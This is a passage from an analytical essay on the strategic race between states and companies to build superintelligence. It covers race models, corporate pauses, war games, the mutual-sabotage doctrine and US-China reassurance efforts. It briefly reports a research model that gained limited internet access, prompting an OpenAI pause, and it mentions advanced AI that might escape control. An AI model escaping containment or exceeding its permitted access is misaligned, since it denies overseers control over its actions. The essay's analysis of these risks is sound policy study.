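| *W* = 0.7, *σ* = 0.1 | 0.8 | 5.9 |

In the first row, a mutual pause is stable if losing control is at least 1.6 times as bad as a safe win is good. Most people would consider human extinction much worse than that. Between the values in the two columns, trust decides the outcome. This range is wide when the winner takes everything and a small lead is decisive. With the first row's values of *W* and *σ*, a state far enough ahead to win an equal race nine times out of ten pauses whatever its rival does once *C* reaches about 1, but the follower keeps racing until *C* reaches about 3.7.

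The assumed 15% risk is a judgement based on surveys. Of more than 2,700 AI researchers surveyed, between 38% and 51% saw at least a 10% chance of disasters on this scale. But they were estimating the risk from advanced AI in general, not from a race between two states. If the risk were 5%, *C* in the first row would have to reach about 2.9 for a mutual pause to be stable.

The model may also understate how much states give up by pausing, because even when both pause, one of them eventually wins, and does so safely. A pause here is therefore closer to careful development than to the ban on superintelligence that many campaigners want, under which nobody would win. Because somebody always builds superintelligence in the equations, *σ* in effect measures how much luck there is in the race, although Roussel and colleagues describe it as uncertainty about whether superintelligence is possible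 at all.

Tan (2026), in *Strategic Preemption Under Shared Catastrophic Risk*, a paper first circulated in December 2025, reaches a much darker conclusion. In Tan's model, even an enormous shared catastrophe does not slow the race. Let *V* be the value of AGI to the winner, *π* the chance that it is safe, *D* the cost of a catastrophe to each side and *I* the cost of deploying it. If the winner takes everything, the payoffs are:

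- Deploying first: *πV* − (1 − *π*)*D* − *I*
- Letting the rival deploy first: −(1 − *π*)*D*

The catastrophe term is the same in both and cancels out, so deploying first is better whenever *V* is greater than *I*/*π*, which is about 1.2 if *π* is 0.85 and *I* is 1. But deploying first has a positive expected value only if *V* is greater than (*I* + (1 − *π*)*D*)/*π*. A worse catastrophe raises only this second threshold, from about 4.7 if *D* is 20 to about 36 if *D* is 200. Tan calls the range between the two thresholds the "suicide region", because there each side rushes to deploy AGI even though it expects to be worse off than if nobody did.

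Tan contrasts this with a nuclear standoff, where a state that holds its fire can expect to survive, so its payoff from waiting is about 0. If *π* is now the chance that a first strike disarms the rival, the threshold for striking is (*I* + (1 − *π*)*D*)/*π*, which with the same numbers is again 4.7 or 36. The more destructive a nuclear war would be, the more a state must stand to gain before it strikes, whereas in Tan's AGI race the threshold stays at 1.2.

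The contrast depends almost entirely on each side expecting its rival to wait too in the nuclear case, but to deploy immediately and with the same risk in the AGI case. If two AI powers expected each other to wait, waiting would be worth at least 0 to both, and the fear of catastrophe would deter them as it deters nuclear powers. In Tan's own equations, AGI also becomes safer the longer research continues, but the comparison between going first and going second leaves out this benefit of waiting.

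Tan partly accepts this point by applying the model only to a race that has already begun. Lisa Abraham, Joshua Kavner and Alvin Moon of the RAND Corporation, a US research institute, modelled the choice before a race starts. According to Tan, they found that mutual restraint can be stable if the harm from misaligned AI exceeds the advantage of moving first.

The models therefore differ mainly in their assumptions about how the rival will behave and whether delay makes AI safer. Racing is hard to avoid if the rival will race anyway, the loser gets almost nothing and delay doesn't make AI safer. If the rival would stop too, and researchers could use the extra time to reduce the risk, even a selfish state has good reason to pause. The second set of assumptions seems more realistic while the leading systems are still some way from superintelligence, because there is time for safety research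 and negotiation. Tan's assumptions become more plausible near the end of a race.

Monitoring shows how close a rival is to deploying AGI, which can make a race safer or more dangerous. In Tan's model, proof that the rival is years away gives the leader time to be careful, but proof that it is about to finish could make the side that is behind deploy an unsafe system. Tan also finds that sharing the prize would remove the suicide region. If *D* is 20, the loser would need about 43% of the prize. Like the third of the prize in the declining-state example, this share helps only if the loser trusts the winner to hand it over.

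It is also unclear whether the two leading states are racing now. Rendall and colleagues see little sign in China's public conduct that it is trying to reach superintelligence first, and they note that the United States has repeatedly loosened its controls on chip exports. But they worry that China may feel compelled to race if Americans keep saying it already is.

Leaders' fear of AI could also change. Roussel and colleagues think it is rising, citing open letters, opinion polls and the safety institutes that governments have founded since 2023. But Rendall and colleagues find that the Trump administration has shown little concern about whether superintelligence would be aligned with human aims. Public alarm is therefore weak evidence that either government's *C* is high enough for a pause.

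### What companies have done

A company that considers itself more careful than its rivals has an extra reason to race. In Tan's model, that reason is worth *D* times the difference between the two companies' chances of building safe AI. Suppose *D* is 20, and a company puts its own chance at 90% and its rival's at 80%. Deploying first is then worth an extra 2 to the company. That is more than the deployment cost of 1, so it would deploy first even if AGI earned it nothing. If its rival is equally confident of being safer, both will rush, and at least one of them is wrong. Tan's example of someone who has argued that a safety-minded company should be at the frontier is Dario Amodei, the head of Anthropic.

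In February 2026, Anthropic dropped its unilateral commitments to pause, a decision that critics cite in The Next Web's *Nobel and Turing winners sign statement calling Anthropic unsafe before IPO* (2026). One would expect this both from a company willing to pause only if its rivals do and from one that no longer wants to pause at all. Only a serious offer of a joint pause could show which kind of company Anthropic is.

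OpenAI paused some of its work twice in one year. Axios's *OpenAI to rewrite its safety rules* (2026) reports that on 18 August the company announced a two-week pause in some of its reinforcement learning, which trains models by rewarding them for success. OpenAI's *Managing frontier AI risk* (2026) explains that the company stopped training and evaluating its most capable models from 20 September to 1 October, after a research model gained limited internet access.

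The second pause responded to a containment failure at OpenAI that the company could fix by itself. Eleven days is a real sacrifice when the leading companies are only weeks apart, so competition doesn't rule out every pause. But a company that paused for six months to solve a problem would lose its place among the leaders, and these two pauses are little evidence that any company would pause that long alone.

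### Two powers or many

Most of these models have only two players. Scholars of international relations have long argued about whether a world with two great powers is more stable than one with several. In 1964, Kenneth Waltz argued that it is, because each power knows its main rival, watches it closely and can respond by building up its own forces. With several powers, a state may misjudge who will side with whom, or leave others to resist an aggressor.

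Karl Deutsch and J. David Singer argued the opposite in the same year. With more powers, each has more possible partners, and an opponent on one issue may later be an ally on another. Two powers form only one pair, while five form ten. Each power can also give less attention to any one quarrel. If it divides its attention equally among four rivals, each gets a quarter. Deutsch and Singer thought that such a system might gain the world some time, but did not expect it to last for ever.

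There is too little historical evidence to tell how the number of great powers affects the risk of war. The Cold War is the only clear modern example of a world with two great powers. Both had nuclear weapons, which may be a better explanation than their number for why they did not go to war with each other.

AI weakens the argument about attention, since a state with enough AI systems could watch every rival closely at once. But it seems to strengthen Waltz's concern about misjudgement, because a power's AI capability is hard to see and could change quickly if that power stole a rival's model weights or allied with another power.

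A pause in the race is harder to maintain when there are more powers. If each power has an independent 90% chance of keeping to it, two powers will both do so 81% of the time, but ten will all do so only about 35% of the time. More rivals also make world domination harder, as in the Lag-Attack-Defence model. An attacker may be too weak after its first war to survive the next.

If the American and Chinese governments could each control their own AI companies, a pause among ten developers would depend largely on those two governments. Cheating would be easier to attribute and punish, but the companies' race would also become tied to the rivalry between the two states.

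### What happened in role-playing games

No one has yet observed states competing for superintelligence, but people have simulated it in games. *Strategic Insights from Simulation Gaming of AI Race Dynamics* (Gruetzemacher, Avin and colleagues, 2024) describes 43 sessions of one such game, Intelligence Rising, held between September 2020 and July 2024. Four teams play two governments, usually the United States and China, and two technology companies. Each turn, every team chooses up to two policy actions and decides how to use its research capacity without knowing the others' choices, and it can keep its own choices secret even afterwards. A facilitator then decides what happens. The most advanced AI in the game would change society as much as farming or the steam engine did, and a team that builds it usually has to roll dice to find out whether it is safe.

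More than one team often reached this level in the final turn, which left a world with several AI powers. Companies tended to side with their own country's government. They stressed safety when talking to governments but often neglected it until the end. Spying and the theft of model weights or research secrets were very common. In quite a few games, the side about to lose attacked the leader to stop it from finishing.

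Teams struggled to reach agreements and struggled even more to keep them. Those that negotiated only near the end usually failed to find terms that suited both states, and when they did sign an agreement, one side often broke it within minutes. The best results came when players recognised the danger early, built trust over several years of game time and agreed on strict verification. Even then, the outcome typically depended on a dice roll.

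These results agree well with the theory of the commitment problem, but the games are weak evidence for it. The three facilitators helped design the game, judged the players' moves and then wrote the study with a fourth colleague. They had written records of only 17 of the 43 games, and they report most patterns without giving counts. In at least 25 games, more than half of the players worked in AI development or governance or were training to do so, and many probably already knew the arguments about AI races.

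The game's design also makes some results more likely. Gruetzemacher and colleagues built it so that companies race ahead unless governments act early. Sessions end at a set time, so a team that breaks an agreement in the closing minutes avoids the consequences a real government would face.

The attacks by losing teams still deserve attention because the rules allowed almost any policy, including surrender or a late offer to share the benefits. Most of the players also knew more than the average politician about the risks of AI, yet many of them attacked when they thought their rival was about to win.

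## Can the threat of sabotage keep the balance?

If states that are losing an AI race are likely to attack the leader, the leader may hesitate to try to win. In *Superintelligence Strategy*, published in March 2025, Dan Hendrycks, Eric Schmidt (a former head of Google) and Alexandr Wang (then head of the data company Scale AI) base a proposal on this idea, which they call mutual assured AI malfunction (MAIM). The name echoes mutual assured destruction (MAD), the Cold War situation in which each superpower could destroy the other even after suffering a nuclear attack. Under MAIM, a state that seeks AI dominance can expect its rivals to disable the project before it succeeds.

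### How the threat would work

A state has a reason to stop a rival from building superintelligence, whether the rival would keep control of it or lose it. Hendrycks, Schmidt and Wang argue that no state would dare to bid for dominance if it knew its rivals had this reason to stop it.

They think AI rivalry already tends towards MAIM, whether or not any government adopts it as a policy. As Hendrycks and Khoja point out, intelligence agencies spy on rivals' technology and prepare attacks on it even when little is at stake. AI projects are also vulnerable. Frontier AI needs billions of dollars' worth of hardware, housed in data centres that are too large and hot to put underground easily. Security at most laboratories is lax, and a powerful state could block the supply of the best chips for months or years.

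This shows that sabotage is possible, but not that the fear of it restrains anyone yet. In the RAND essay *Promoting Stability on the Path to Superintelligence*, Mazarr sees no sign that either the United States or China expects a sudden defeat. American officials assume they can stay ahead, and most reports describe Chinese officials as expecting a gradual competition. Threats might begin only when superintelligence looks close, so for now MAIM is better understood as a forecast.

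Sabotage could range from mild to severe. Covert operations might spoil a training run without revealing who was responsible. Open cyberattacks might shut down data centres, and physical ("kinetic") attacks might destroy them. A rival might escalate further, to wider hostilities against targets unrelated to AI. *AI Sovereignty* (2026) adds a quieter method, in which a rival stirs up local opposition to data centres and the power and water projects they need.

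A state that went straight to missiles could start a war by mistake, so Hendrycks, Schmidt and Wang propose ways to make the standoff more stable. Rivals would tell each other their escalation ladder, a series of steps from mild to severe sabotage, so that the victim could back down before the next step. They would build data centres far from cities, where an attack would kill few civilians, and would avoid protecting AI projects so heavily that sabotage became impossible. They would also let each other check what large data centres were doing, so that nobody attacked one that only ran chatbots.

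For the threat to work, a state must be able to see and disrupt a rival's project, and the rival must believe the state would do so. *AI Governance to Avoid Extinction* (2025), which describes such a regime as a possible default, likewise says that stability requires each side to have enough visibility into the other's project and enough capability to sabotage it. A weakness in any of the three conditions weakens the threat. Suppose a state thinks its rival is 90% likely to notice a bid in time, 90% likely to act if it notices, and 90% likely to succeed if it acts. The state should then expect its rival to stop the bid about 73% of the time. If each chance were 70%, the figure would be about 34%.

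### The comparison with nuclear deterrence

In *Mutual sabotage of AI probably won't work*, Wildeford and Delaney list seven features that made nuclear deterrence effective. They find that MAIM lacks four of them and may lack the other three.

| Feature | Nuclear deterrence | AI sabotage | Verdict |
|---|---|---|---|
| Clear red line | A nuclear launch is unmistakable | AI progress comes in small steps | Missing |
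| Visibility | States can see missiles coming in time to react | A project may be secret, or its strength hard to judge | Missing |
| Attribution | The victim knows who attacked | AI could imitate another state's methods | Missing |
| Surviving a first strike | Enough weapons survive to retaliate | Nobody knows what an AI-enabled attack could disable | Uncertain |
| Effective response | The attacker cannot stop the retaliation | Sabotage may fail, or the victim may rebuild | Uncertain |
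| Control of the weapon | Warheads do not launch themselves | Advanced AI might escape control | Uncertain |
| Shared understanding | Both sides know how deterrence works | Few governments think in these terms yet | Missing |

Hendrycks and Khoja reply that this is the wrong test, because MAD threatens retaliation while MAIM threatens preemption. They compare MAIM to American efforts to stop Iran's nuclear programme. Their reply succeeds on attribution and on surviving a first strike, since a state may abandon a project because it expects sabotage, whoever carries it out. But preemption still requires visibility, an effective attack and some shared idea of what will provoke one. The comparison with Iran also leaves out that Iran, unlike the United States and China, cannot answer an attack with nuclear weapons.

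MAIM also creates pressure to preempt, which Mazarr describes as an inversion of the logic of MAD. In the Cold War, neither side could gain by striking first. A state that received an uncertain warning could wait, because its submarines would survive to retaliate if the warning proved true. Under MAIM, a state that waits too long may never be able to respond, since the winner's AI could defeat any retaliation. It therefore has to act on weaker evidence.

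### Knowing when to strike

Hendrycks has proposed fully automated AI research, or a "recursion", as one red line. Wildeford and Delaney object that a state could approach any such line by "salami slicing", taking steps so small that none seems worth a war. In *Refining MAIM* (2025), an essay for the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), David Abecassis adds that general-purpose models become better at AI research whether or not their developers intend it. They can also improve considerably after training.

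A state might speed up its research greatly without crossing the line. If AI systems did 90% of the work in almost no time and people did the remaining 10% at their old speed, research would take about a tenth of the time it used to. If AI did 99% of the work, it would take about a hundredth. Shortages of compute would reduce these gains, but a rival could be in danger well before the research was fully automated.

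Hendrycks and Khoja answer that a deterrent can be vague. American generals have indicated that they would respond with nuclear force to a sufficiently destructive cyberattack on critical infrastructure. They have not said exactly how destructive, and nobody has taken down the power grid. This is a good reply to anyone who demands a precise threshold, but a vague threshold works only if both sides can tell roughly where they are in relation to it. Everyone would notice if the grid failed, whereas a state could automate its research without outsiders knowing.

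Jason Ross Arnold, writing in AI Frontiers, doubts that states can reliably track their rivals' progress. New algorithms, which are hard to see from outside, may matter as much as chips and data centres. In January 2025, the Chinese company DeepSeek surprised American policymakers with R1, a model that had cost much less to develop than its American rivals. Research is also spread over many laboratories, and a state that fears sabotage has good reason to hide its progress. Spying may make matters worse, because an agent sent to check on a project could also steal its secrets.

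A state that overlooks a real bid may end up under its rival's control, while one that mistakes a national cloud-computing scheme for a bid may start a war. Suppose there is a 5% chance in a given year that a rival is making a bid, and that intelligence agencies raise the alarm in 90% of the years with a bid and in 10% of the years without one. They would then raise it in 4.5% + 9.5% = 14% of all years, and about two thirds of their alarms would be false.

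Hendrycks and Khoja respond that poor visibility makes any race to superintelligence dangerous, with or without MAIM. They are right, but a policy of sabotaging suspicious projects would turn more false alarms into attacks. Their remedy is transparency, and *Superintelligence Strategy* suggests that states could use the threat of sabotage to demand inspections. Abecassis calls this circular, because a state needs the inspections to know when to carry out the threat. A state could avoid this problem by threatening any large data centre whose owner refused inspection. But the target might be an ordinary business, and the other state might well treat the demand as blackmail.

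Even a state that sees a bid clearly needs time to respond. Abecassis fears that a recursion could leave too little. Hendrycks and Khoja expect one to take months, but even then an escalation ladder would use up much of that time. Suppose a recursion takes six months, and a rival needs two months to detect it and one to decide what to do. If the rival waits a month after each act of sabotage to see whether the other side backs down, it has time for only three acts. If the recursion were faster, the rival would have to give fewer warnings or start with harsher measures.

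There may not even be a clear moment at which to start counting. The Washington think tank CNAS (2026) divides the race into four phases, including one in which a single state is about to reach AGI, but warns that the phases may blur together if AGI does not arrive at one observable moment. Abecassis would therefore move the red line much earlier, to the production of advanced chips or the concentration of compute in data centres. Hendrycks and Khoja also allow for earlier red lines if one at recursion proves too late. Earlier lines would delay some of the benefits of advanced AI, but outsiders could see when a line was crossed and would have time to act.

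### Would a state carry out the threat?

Fear of retaliation could deter a state from carrying out sabotage, and Wildeford and Delaney consider this the biggest threat to MAIM's credibility. In 2018 the American government said it might respond to a sufficiently damaging cyberattack with a nuclear strike. China's leaders might therefore accept the risk of American dominance rather than risk nuclear war. Suppose sabotage would cut the chance of American dominance from 30% to 10%, and China's leaders consider nuclear war five times as bad as dominance. Sabotage is then worthwhile to them only if it carries less than a 4% chance of nuclear war. A covert cyberattack might carry a risk that low, but a missile attack on American soil probably would not.

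Mazarr and his RAND colleagues Iskander Rehman and Karl Mueller argue that neither country could physically attack hundreds of AI-related targets in the other's homeland without using nuclear weapons. They also fear that the two sides would watch each other so anxiously that they would create a "hair-trigger balance of AI terror".

Hendrycks and Khoja answer that a bid for total dominance is itself aggression, so sabotaging it would be self-defence. They expect governments to accept this as they come to understand the stakes, and note that MAD would have sounded absurd in 1930. Attitudes may well change, but a more acceptable attack can still provoke a nuclear response. Their own example of a successful vague threat counts against them, because if the fear of American nuclear weapons protects the power grid, it may protect data centres too.

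The escalation ladder is a better answer, because a state can begin with attacks that nobody would go to war over. Cyberattacks between rivals are already common, and a state that moves gradually to harsher measures shows it is serious. But the attacks a state can most believably threaten also do the least damage.

Kluth, in *The AI panic needs some nuclear metaphors*, compares the AI rivalry to chicken, the game in which two drivers speed towards each other and the one who swerves loses. A driver can win by appearing unable to swerve. Wildeford and Delaney note that the United States could try something similar by promising massive retaliation for any attack on its AI projects. If China had made an equally firm promise to attack those projects, neither side could back down without breaking its word.

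### Would the threat change the rival's mind?

A believable threat may still fail to deter. Rehman, Mueller and Mazarr, quoted by Hendrycks and Khoja, point out that a state loses its AI programme whether it halts voluntarily or its rivals sabotage it. If both outcomes are equally bad, the state might as well race, since it may escape sabotage.

Suppose a state values dominance at 10, holding back at 3 and being sabotaged at 1. If its chance of success is *x*, the expected value of racing is 10*x* + (1 − *x*) = 1 + 9*x*, which is more than 3 if *x* is above 22%. To deter the state, its rivals must be able to stop more than 78% of bids for dominance. If they had a 90% chance of meeting each of the three conditions, they would stop only 73%. If the state valued dominance at 30, they would have to stop about 93%. And if it valued being sabotaged at 3, the same as holding back, any chance of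 success would justify racing.

Hendrycks and Khoja reply that MAIM would be useful even against a state that kept racing despite the threat of sabotage. They argue that the state would have to spend heavily on protection, leaving less for research, and that its rivals would learn its intentions when it continued after milder sabotage. This is a reasonable argument that MAIM could slow a determined state, but relying on it largely means giving up the claim that MAIM would deter one.

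The red line they propose supports a stronger reply. If the threat applies only to recursion, a state that gives up its bid can keep its chips and go on developing AI by slower methods. It would then lose far less by holding back than by being sabotaged, contrary to what the RAND researchers assume. But this works only if both sides can tell recursion from ordinary AI research, which is the difficulty with red lines already raised.

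Sabotage may also only delay a project. Abecassis notes that developers can restore an earlier saved version of a damaged model. Even Stuxnet, the computer worm that attacked Iran's uranium centrifuges, probably affected only 11% of the centrifuges it could have affected. When rivals are close, a delay may change who leads. If the leader is four months ahead and sabotage delays it by six, the saboteur is two months ahead and becomes the obvious target. Unless both agree to stop, they may keep sabotaging each other.

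### Protected computing and additional powers

MAIM depends on AI projects remaining vulnerable, but a state that expects sabotage has a reason to protect its own. It could bury its data centres, improve their computer security or spread training over many places. Suppose it divides its compute equally among ten sites, and an attacker has an independent 80% chance of disabling each one. The attacker then has about an 11% chance of disabling all ten. On average two sites survive, so research might continue at a fifth of its former speed.

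Hendrycks and Khoja expect the time and cost of such protection to put a state at a disadvantage in the race. That is a serious obstacle for the next few years, but in the longer run a state that feared for its survival would probably build the protection anyway. *Against racing to AGI* (2025) warns that if projects could resist cyberattacks and other sabotage, only missile attacks would be left as a threat, and the situation would become dangerously unstable. A state would then have no milder way to show its alarm.

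Leaving projects vulnerable to sabotage also risks theft, because weak security that lets a rival interfere with a model may let thieves copy it. In the comments on Wildeford and Delaney's essay, a defender of MAIM argued that stealing a rival's model weights could count as sabotage, since it narrows the gap between the two states. But the weights might also reach criminals or terrorists, and threats against data centres would not deter them.

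Other RAND researchers would rather make AI projects harder to attack. Mazarr recommends hiding, dispersing and hardening them, and *The AGI Rideout Strategy for Reducing Strategic Risk and Promoting Stability* (Frelinger and Mueller, 2026) also calls for a more resilient AI industry. If neither side could disable the other's AI, neither would gain much by striking first, which is closer to how MAD kept the peace. But that resilience would leave no good way to stop a sudden bid for dominance. Mazarr accepts that risk because he expects superintelligence to emerge in many small steps and unevenly across fields. Resilience is the safer policy if he is right, but if recursion produced a sudden leap, rivals would have given up their best chance of stopping it.

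Additional powers would make a bid for dominance harder to complete, but they would also make mistakes more likely. If three rivals each had an independent 50% chance of stopping a bid, at least one would stop it about 88% of the time. However, each power would have more rivals to watch. Two powers watching each other could raise a false alarm in two ways, while four powers watching three rivals each could do so in twelve. If each of these had a 5% chance of happening in a given year, the chance of at least one false alarm would rise from about 10% with two powers to 46% with four.

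Russia is an obvious candidate for a third power. In TIME's *The Nuclear-Level Risk of Superintelligent AI*, Hendrycks, Schmidt and Wang suggest that Vladimir Putin, who has little chance of getting superintelligence first, might threaten sabotage just as Xi Jinping would. IAPS thinks Russia may have even more reason to threaten it than China, which can hope to catch up. Russia has little frontier AI to lose, so the United States and China could not deter it by threatening to sabotage its projects in return. A deal between those two to develop superintelligence slowly together might not reassure Russia either. Hendrycks and Khoja acknowledge that a state like Russia might prefer war if it lost hope of disrupting the leaders or stealing their models. A third power also makes attribution important again, because the United States might blame China for a Russian attack.

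### Models and war games

*Equilibrium Strategies on the Path to Artificial General Intelligence* (Root, 2026) models the race between the United States and China as a series of games. The first is a one-off prisoner's dilemma in which cooperation gives the highest economic growth, but the dominant equilibrium is mutual sabotage. AI-enabled "wonder weapons", repeated play and the option of a preemptive strike make the rivalry less stable. The prospects improve only when Root adds dangers that build up over time, such as misuse or misaligned AI, which could give both states a reason to cooperate on preventing the spread of the technology.

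Root's model supports the forecast that rivals will want to sabotage each other. It gives less support to the hope that the threat alone will keep the balance, because in the first game both states carry out the sabotage and end up worse off than if neither had.

In the tabletop exercises that Abecassis describes, the American and Chinese teams also often sabotaged each other's AI projects in secret, which slowed both sides down. But he has not yet seen spying, cyberattacks or even physical strikes halt AI development in a game. He admits that the sample is limited, and players in a game risk nothing by escalating. The developers of Intelligence Rising, where losing teams sometimes attacked the leader, have become more concerned about such attacks, according to Axios' *Seeing the future of AI* (2025).

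Delaney later reviewed the debate for IAPS and estimated about a 25% chance that MAIM would slow AI development by at least six months. This is the product of three estimates: a 70% chance that China will expect near-total disempowerment if the United States gets superintelligence alone, a 60% chance that it will then resort to effective sabotage, and a 60% chance that the United States will back down. These are one analyst's judgements, and he notes that the last two affect each other, since China is less likely to act if it expects the United States to escalate. He thinks that even if a standoff formed, whether it lasted would depend on whether each side could verify that the other was not secretly racing ahead.

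## Can promises and talks reassure a rival that is falling behind?

A state that is losing an AI race has less reason to attack the leader if it expects to survive the leader's victory. In the earlier bargaining example, the declining state would have kept the peace in return for a guaranteed third of the later prize. Patell and Guest (2026), in *Demonstrating Restraint*, ask how the United States could make a more basic guarantee, that it would never use superior AI to destroy another state's independence. They call such an attack "trampling" and a policy of ruling it out "restraint". They leave open whether AI will ever make trampling possible, because a government that believes it will may start a preventive war even if that belief is wrong.

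### Why ordinary signals are weak

A promise that costs nothing is weak evidence, since an aggressive government would make it too. States therefore attach costs to their promises. Following the political scientist Kai Quek, Patell and Guest distinguish four kinds of costly signal:

| Signal | When the state pays | Does keeping the promise save it the cost? | Example |
|---|---|---|---|
| Tying hands | Later | Yes | A public pledge that would be embarrassing to break |
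| Sunk cost | Now | No | Building a military base abroad |
| Instalment cost | Later | No | Maintaining that base |
| Reducible cost | Now | Yes, the state gets its money back | A deposit held by a third party |

Their model shows why sunk and instalment costs don't work here. Suppose peace is worth 0 to both sides, and dominance is worth 10 to an aggressive American government and 0 to a restrained one. A preventive war would leave each side at −5, and being trampled would leave the rival at −50.

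A restrained government would pay a sunk cost of 4 to avoid a war that costs 5. But an aggressive government would pay it too, because it expects to take 10 later and end up with 6, so the rival can't tell from the payment which kind of government it faces. Only a cost above 15 would deter the aggressive government, and the restrained one would choose war over any cost above 5. Costs paid in instalments fail for the same reason.

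Tying hands can work if the penalty is large enough. With a penalty of 4, an aggressive government still gains 6 by breaking its promise. With a penalty of 12, it would lose 2, so it keeps its word. Both kinds of government would then make the promise and keep it. The rival would never find out which kind it faced, but it would no longer need to. A deposit of 12 would have the same effect.

In practice, few penalties are as large as the gains from dominance. Voters may not punish a president for breaking a promise to a foreign adversary, especially if their country gains from it, and a state that dominated the world would care less about its reputation abroad. A penalty that seems large today may seem trivial to a state that AI has made far richer and stronger, which Patell and Guest call the power-shift problem. A penalty of 12, for example, would not deter a state if dominance turned out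 to be worth 100.

The type-shift problem is that the government may change. Elections bring in new leaders, and a leader close to overwhelming power may start wanting to use it. In the example, the rival would tolerate at most a 10% chance of trampling, because a 10% chance of losing 50 is as bad as going to war. If each presidential election had a 5% chance of producing an aggressive government, the risk over three elections would be about 14%, and the rival would do better to attack. A penalty above 10 would also restrain the new government, so the problem arises when the penalty is weaker or the government values dominance more than anyone had expected.

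A leader's personal assurances may not outlast his time in office. In November 2026, Donald Trump told Xi Jinping that they would never have trouble "as long as you and I are in charge of things", but Trump has two years left in the White House, according to The Straits Times' *Xi embraces Trump as China’s best option to contain chip row*.

### Why a rival's doubts help

These results assume that the United States will certainly gain a decisive advantage. A real rival would be unsure whether such an advantage is possible, whether the United States will gain it, and whether the United States would then use it to trample anyone. Suppose the rival puts these chances at 50%, 50% and 60%. The overall risk is then 15%, above the 10% it will tolerate. Measures that lowered only the last chance, from 60% to 36%, would bring the overall risk down to 9%, and the rival would hold back. If the rival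 had been certain of the first two, the same measures would have left the risk at 36%.

Reassurance can also be temporary, because a rival that expects to catch up within a few years has to trust the leader only until then.

This is the most hopeful part of Patell and Guest's argument, but it depends on what the rival believes. If Delaney is right that China will probably expect near-total disempowerment, China will have much less doubt about the outcome, so modest measures will be less likely to reassure it.

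### What a government could do now

Some of the measures Patell and Guest propose need no new technology. American officials could keep telling their foreign counterparts that the United States respects other states' sovereignty. Each statement is easy to make, but repeating it for years gives a rival some evidence that American aims have not changed. AI developers could write the same principle into the documents that define how their models should behave. But a later government could have the principle removed, and anyone who holds a model's weights can cheaply undo the training that makes it refuse certain requests.

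Congress could insist on a say before any first strike, so that a president who broke the promise would face more opposition at home. Such a law would need to be worded to cover attacks by AI systems. A bill introduced in 2014 covered combat operations that involve members of the armed forces and last more than a week, but an AI attack might involve no service members and end sooner. Covert attacks are harder for Congress to control, because the president can sometimes inform only eight of its leaders, or delay informing any of them.

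The Pentagon could also stop hiding AI weapons projects from most of the congressional committees that oversee it. But a rival might take new rules for AI weapons as a sign that such weapons were close, and be alarmed rather than reassured. Appointing officials with a record of restraint is less risky, though restraint in ordinary times is poor evidence of how someone would behave with overwhelming power.

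Patell and Guest think no single measure would be enough, but several together might be. That is plausible if the rival needs only a little reassurance. However, most of the measures last only while the American government wants them to, so one aggressive administration could undo several at once.

### Guarantees that would survive a change of mind

A stronger approach is to remove the option of attack, which Patell and Guest call a foreclosure guarantee. The United States might build AI systems that lacked the abilities needed for trampling, or that refused to use them no matter who gave the order. Nobody yet knows how to make a model refuse reliably. The rival would also have to confirm that the known models were safe and that no secret ones existed. Even a harmless research system might discover something that people could turn into a weapon, or help build a successor without the restriction.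 Rules built into AI chips could enforce some limits, but that technology may be several years away.

Patell and Guest also describe three more speculative mechanisms, and consider it very unlikely that the United States would accept them today.

In an escrow, the United States would deposit valuable assets with a third party and lose them if it broke its promise. If the assets were due back on a fixed date, it could wait until it had them and then attack. Patell and Guest therefore suggest keeping AI chips in a country that the United States does not control. Americans could use the chips remotely for as long as the peace lasted, and the host could seize or destroy them after an attack. The main difficulty is the size of the deposit, since losing one small enough for Congress to accept might matter little to a country that AI had made much richer. The United States might also retake the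 chips by force, although it would then have to strike the host and the rival at the same time.

Active shields are weapons that can fire only in defence. They would reassure a rival only if they made up most of the arsenal and the rival was sure that nobody could alter them. The owner would also try to fool them by faking an attack on itself, and the enemy would try to fool them by hiding a real one. A simpler version is a missile that disables itself if it enters the rival's airspace. It would be easier to design and check because it only has to detect its own location. But it could not retaliate against the rival's territory, so a state that gave up too many ordinary missiles would weaken its nuclear deterrent.

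Automatic degradation would lock or destroy some of a state's own assets, such as the power supply of its military data centres, if sensors detected that it had struck first. The 2015 nuclear agreement with Iran contained a similar rule, under which United Nations sanctions would return if one party reported a serious breach, unless the Security Council voted to keep them lifted. Britain, France and Germany used the rule in 2025, but Russia and China refused to recognise the result. An automatic mechanism would prevent such refusals, but nobody could correct its mistakes. A rival that could forge evidence of a first strike could cripple an innocent state. The owner could also escape the mechanism by building replacements, unless it covered new systems as well.

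### What Washington and Beijing have agreed

The US and Chinese governments have so far used only diplomacy, the easiest of these tools. *Beijing and Washington Can Build AI Safety Despite Mutual Distrust* (Xiao, 2026) notes that Trump and Xi agreed in May 2026 to start a dialogue on AI, after their governments had held no official talks on the subject since May 2024. At a summit in Washington that September, they set up the US-China Super Intelligence Dialogue to exchange views on risks and benefits, and agreed to create a channel for communicating about AI incidents.

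ChinaTechNews's *U.S. And China Vow Greater Cooperation On AI* (2026) quotes both governments' texts. They are almost identical, except that the American text uses "super intelligence" where the Chinese text uses "AI". The White House had announced that both leaders agreed to use Trump's preferred term. The difference is trivial, but it shows that the two sides could leave the same meeting with different accounts of what they had agreed.

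Trump also did little to reassure China about American aims. According to CBS News' *Trump and Xi agree to set up AI safety channel*, he said that the United States would not be "putting on brakes" and led China by at least a year. Public tests suggest that the lead is a matter of months, and exaggerating it makes China more afraid of losing.

The American and Chinese accounts differed more after the leaders met again in Shenzhen on 19 November. Trump announced "joint guardrails". The Treasury secretary, Scott Bessent, said the two leaders had agreed that humans should always be involved in military decisions made with AI, and that AI should not act autonomously in major military actions (Frudd, *Bessent*, 2026). China's state news agency Xinhua gave a more general account, in which Xi told Trump that the two countries should work together to prevent security risks and keep AI under human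 control (quoted in Rediff, *Humans Will Always Control AI In Military Situations*, 2026). No written statement released after the talks contained the military agreement, according to Voice of America's *US, China leaders agree on human control of military SI* (2026).

That agreement has no text, so nobody can say what would break it. An officer who approves a machine's list of targets in a few seconds counts as "involved", and "major" could mean almost anything. In any case, China could not see how American forces used AI, and it had other reasons for doubt. According to Frudd, the Pentagon had announced plans for an Autonomous Warfare Command seven weeks earlier. Three days before the leaders met, the United States tightened its controls on Chinese companies' use of AI chips in foreign data centres, according to CNA's *Warm embrace, fragile truce*.

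### What a hotline can do without verification

The September agreements do more to prevent a war neither side wants than to reassure a rival that is falling behind. Erica Lonergan, in War on the Rocks (2026), compares them with Cold War confidence-building measures, which were voluntary steps to make rivals more transparent to each other. She does not count the agreements as arms control because they include no verification or enforcement and do not change the balance of AI power.

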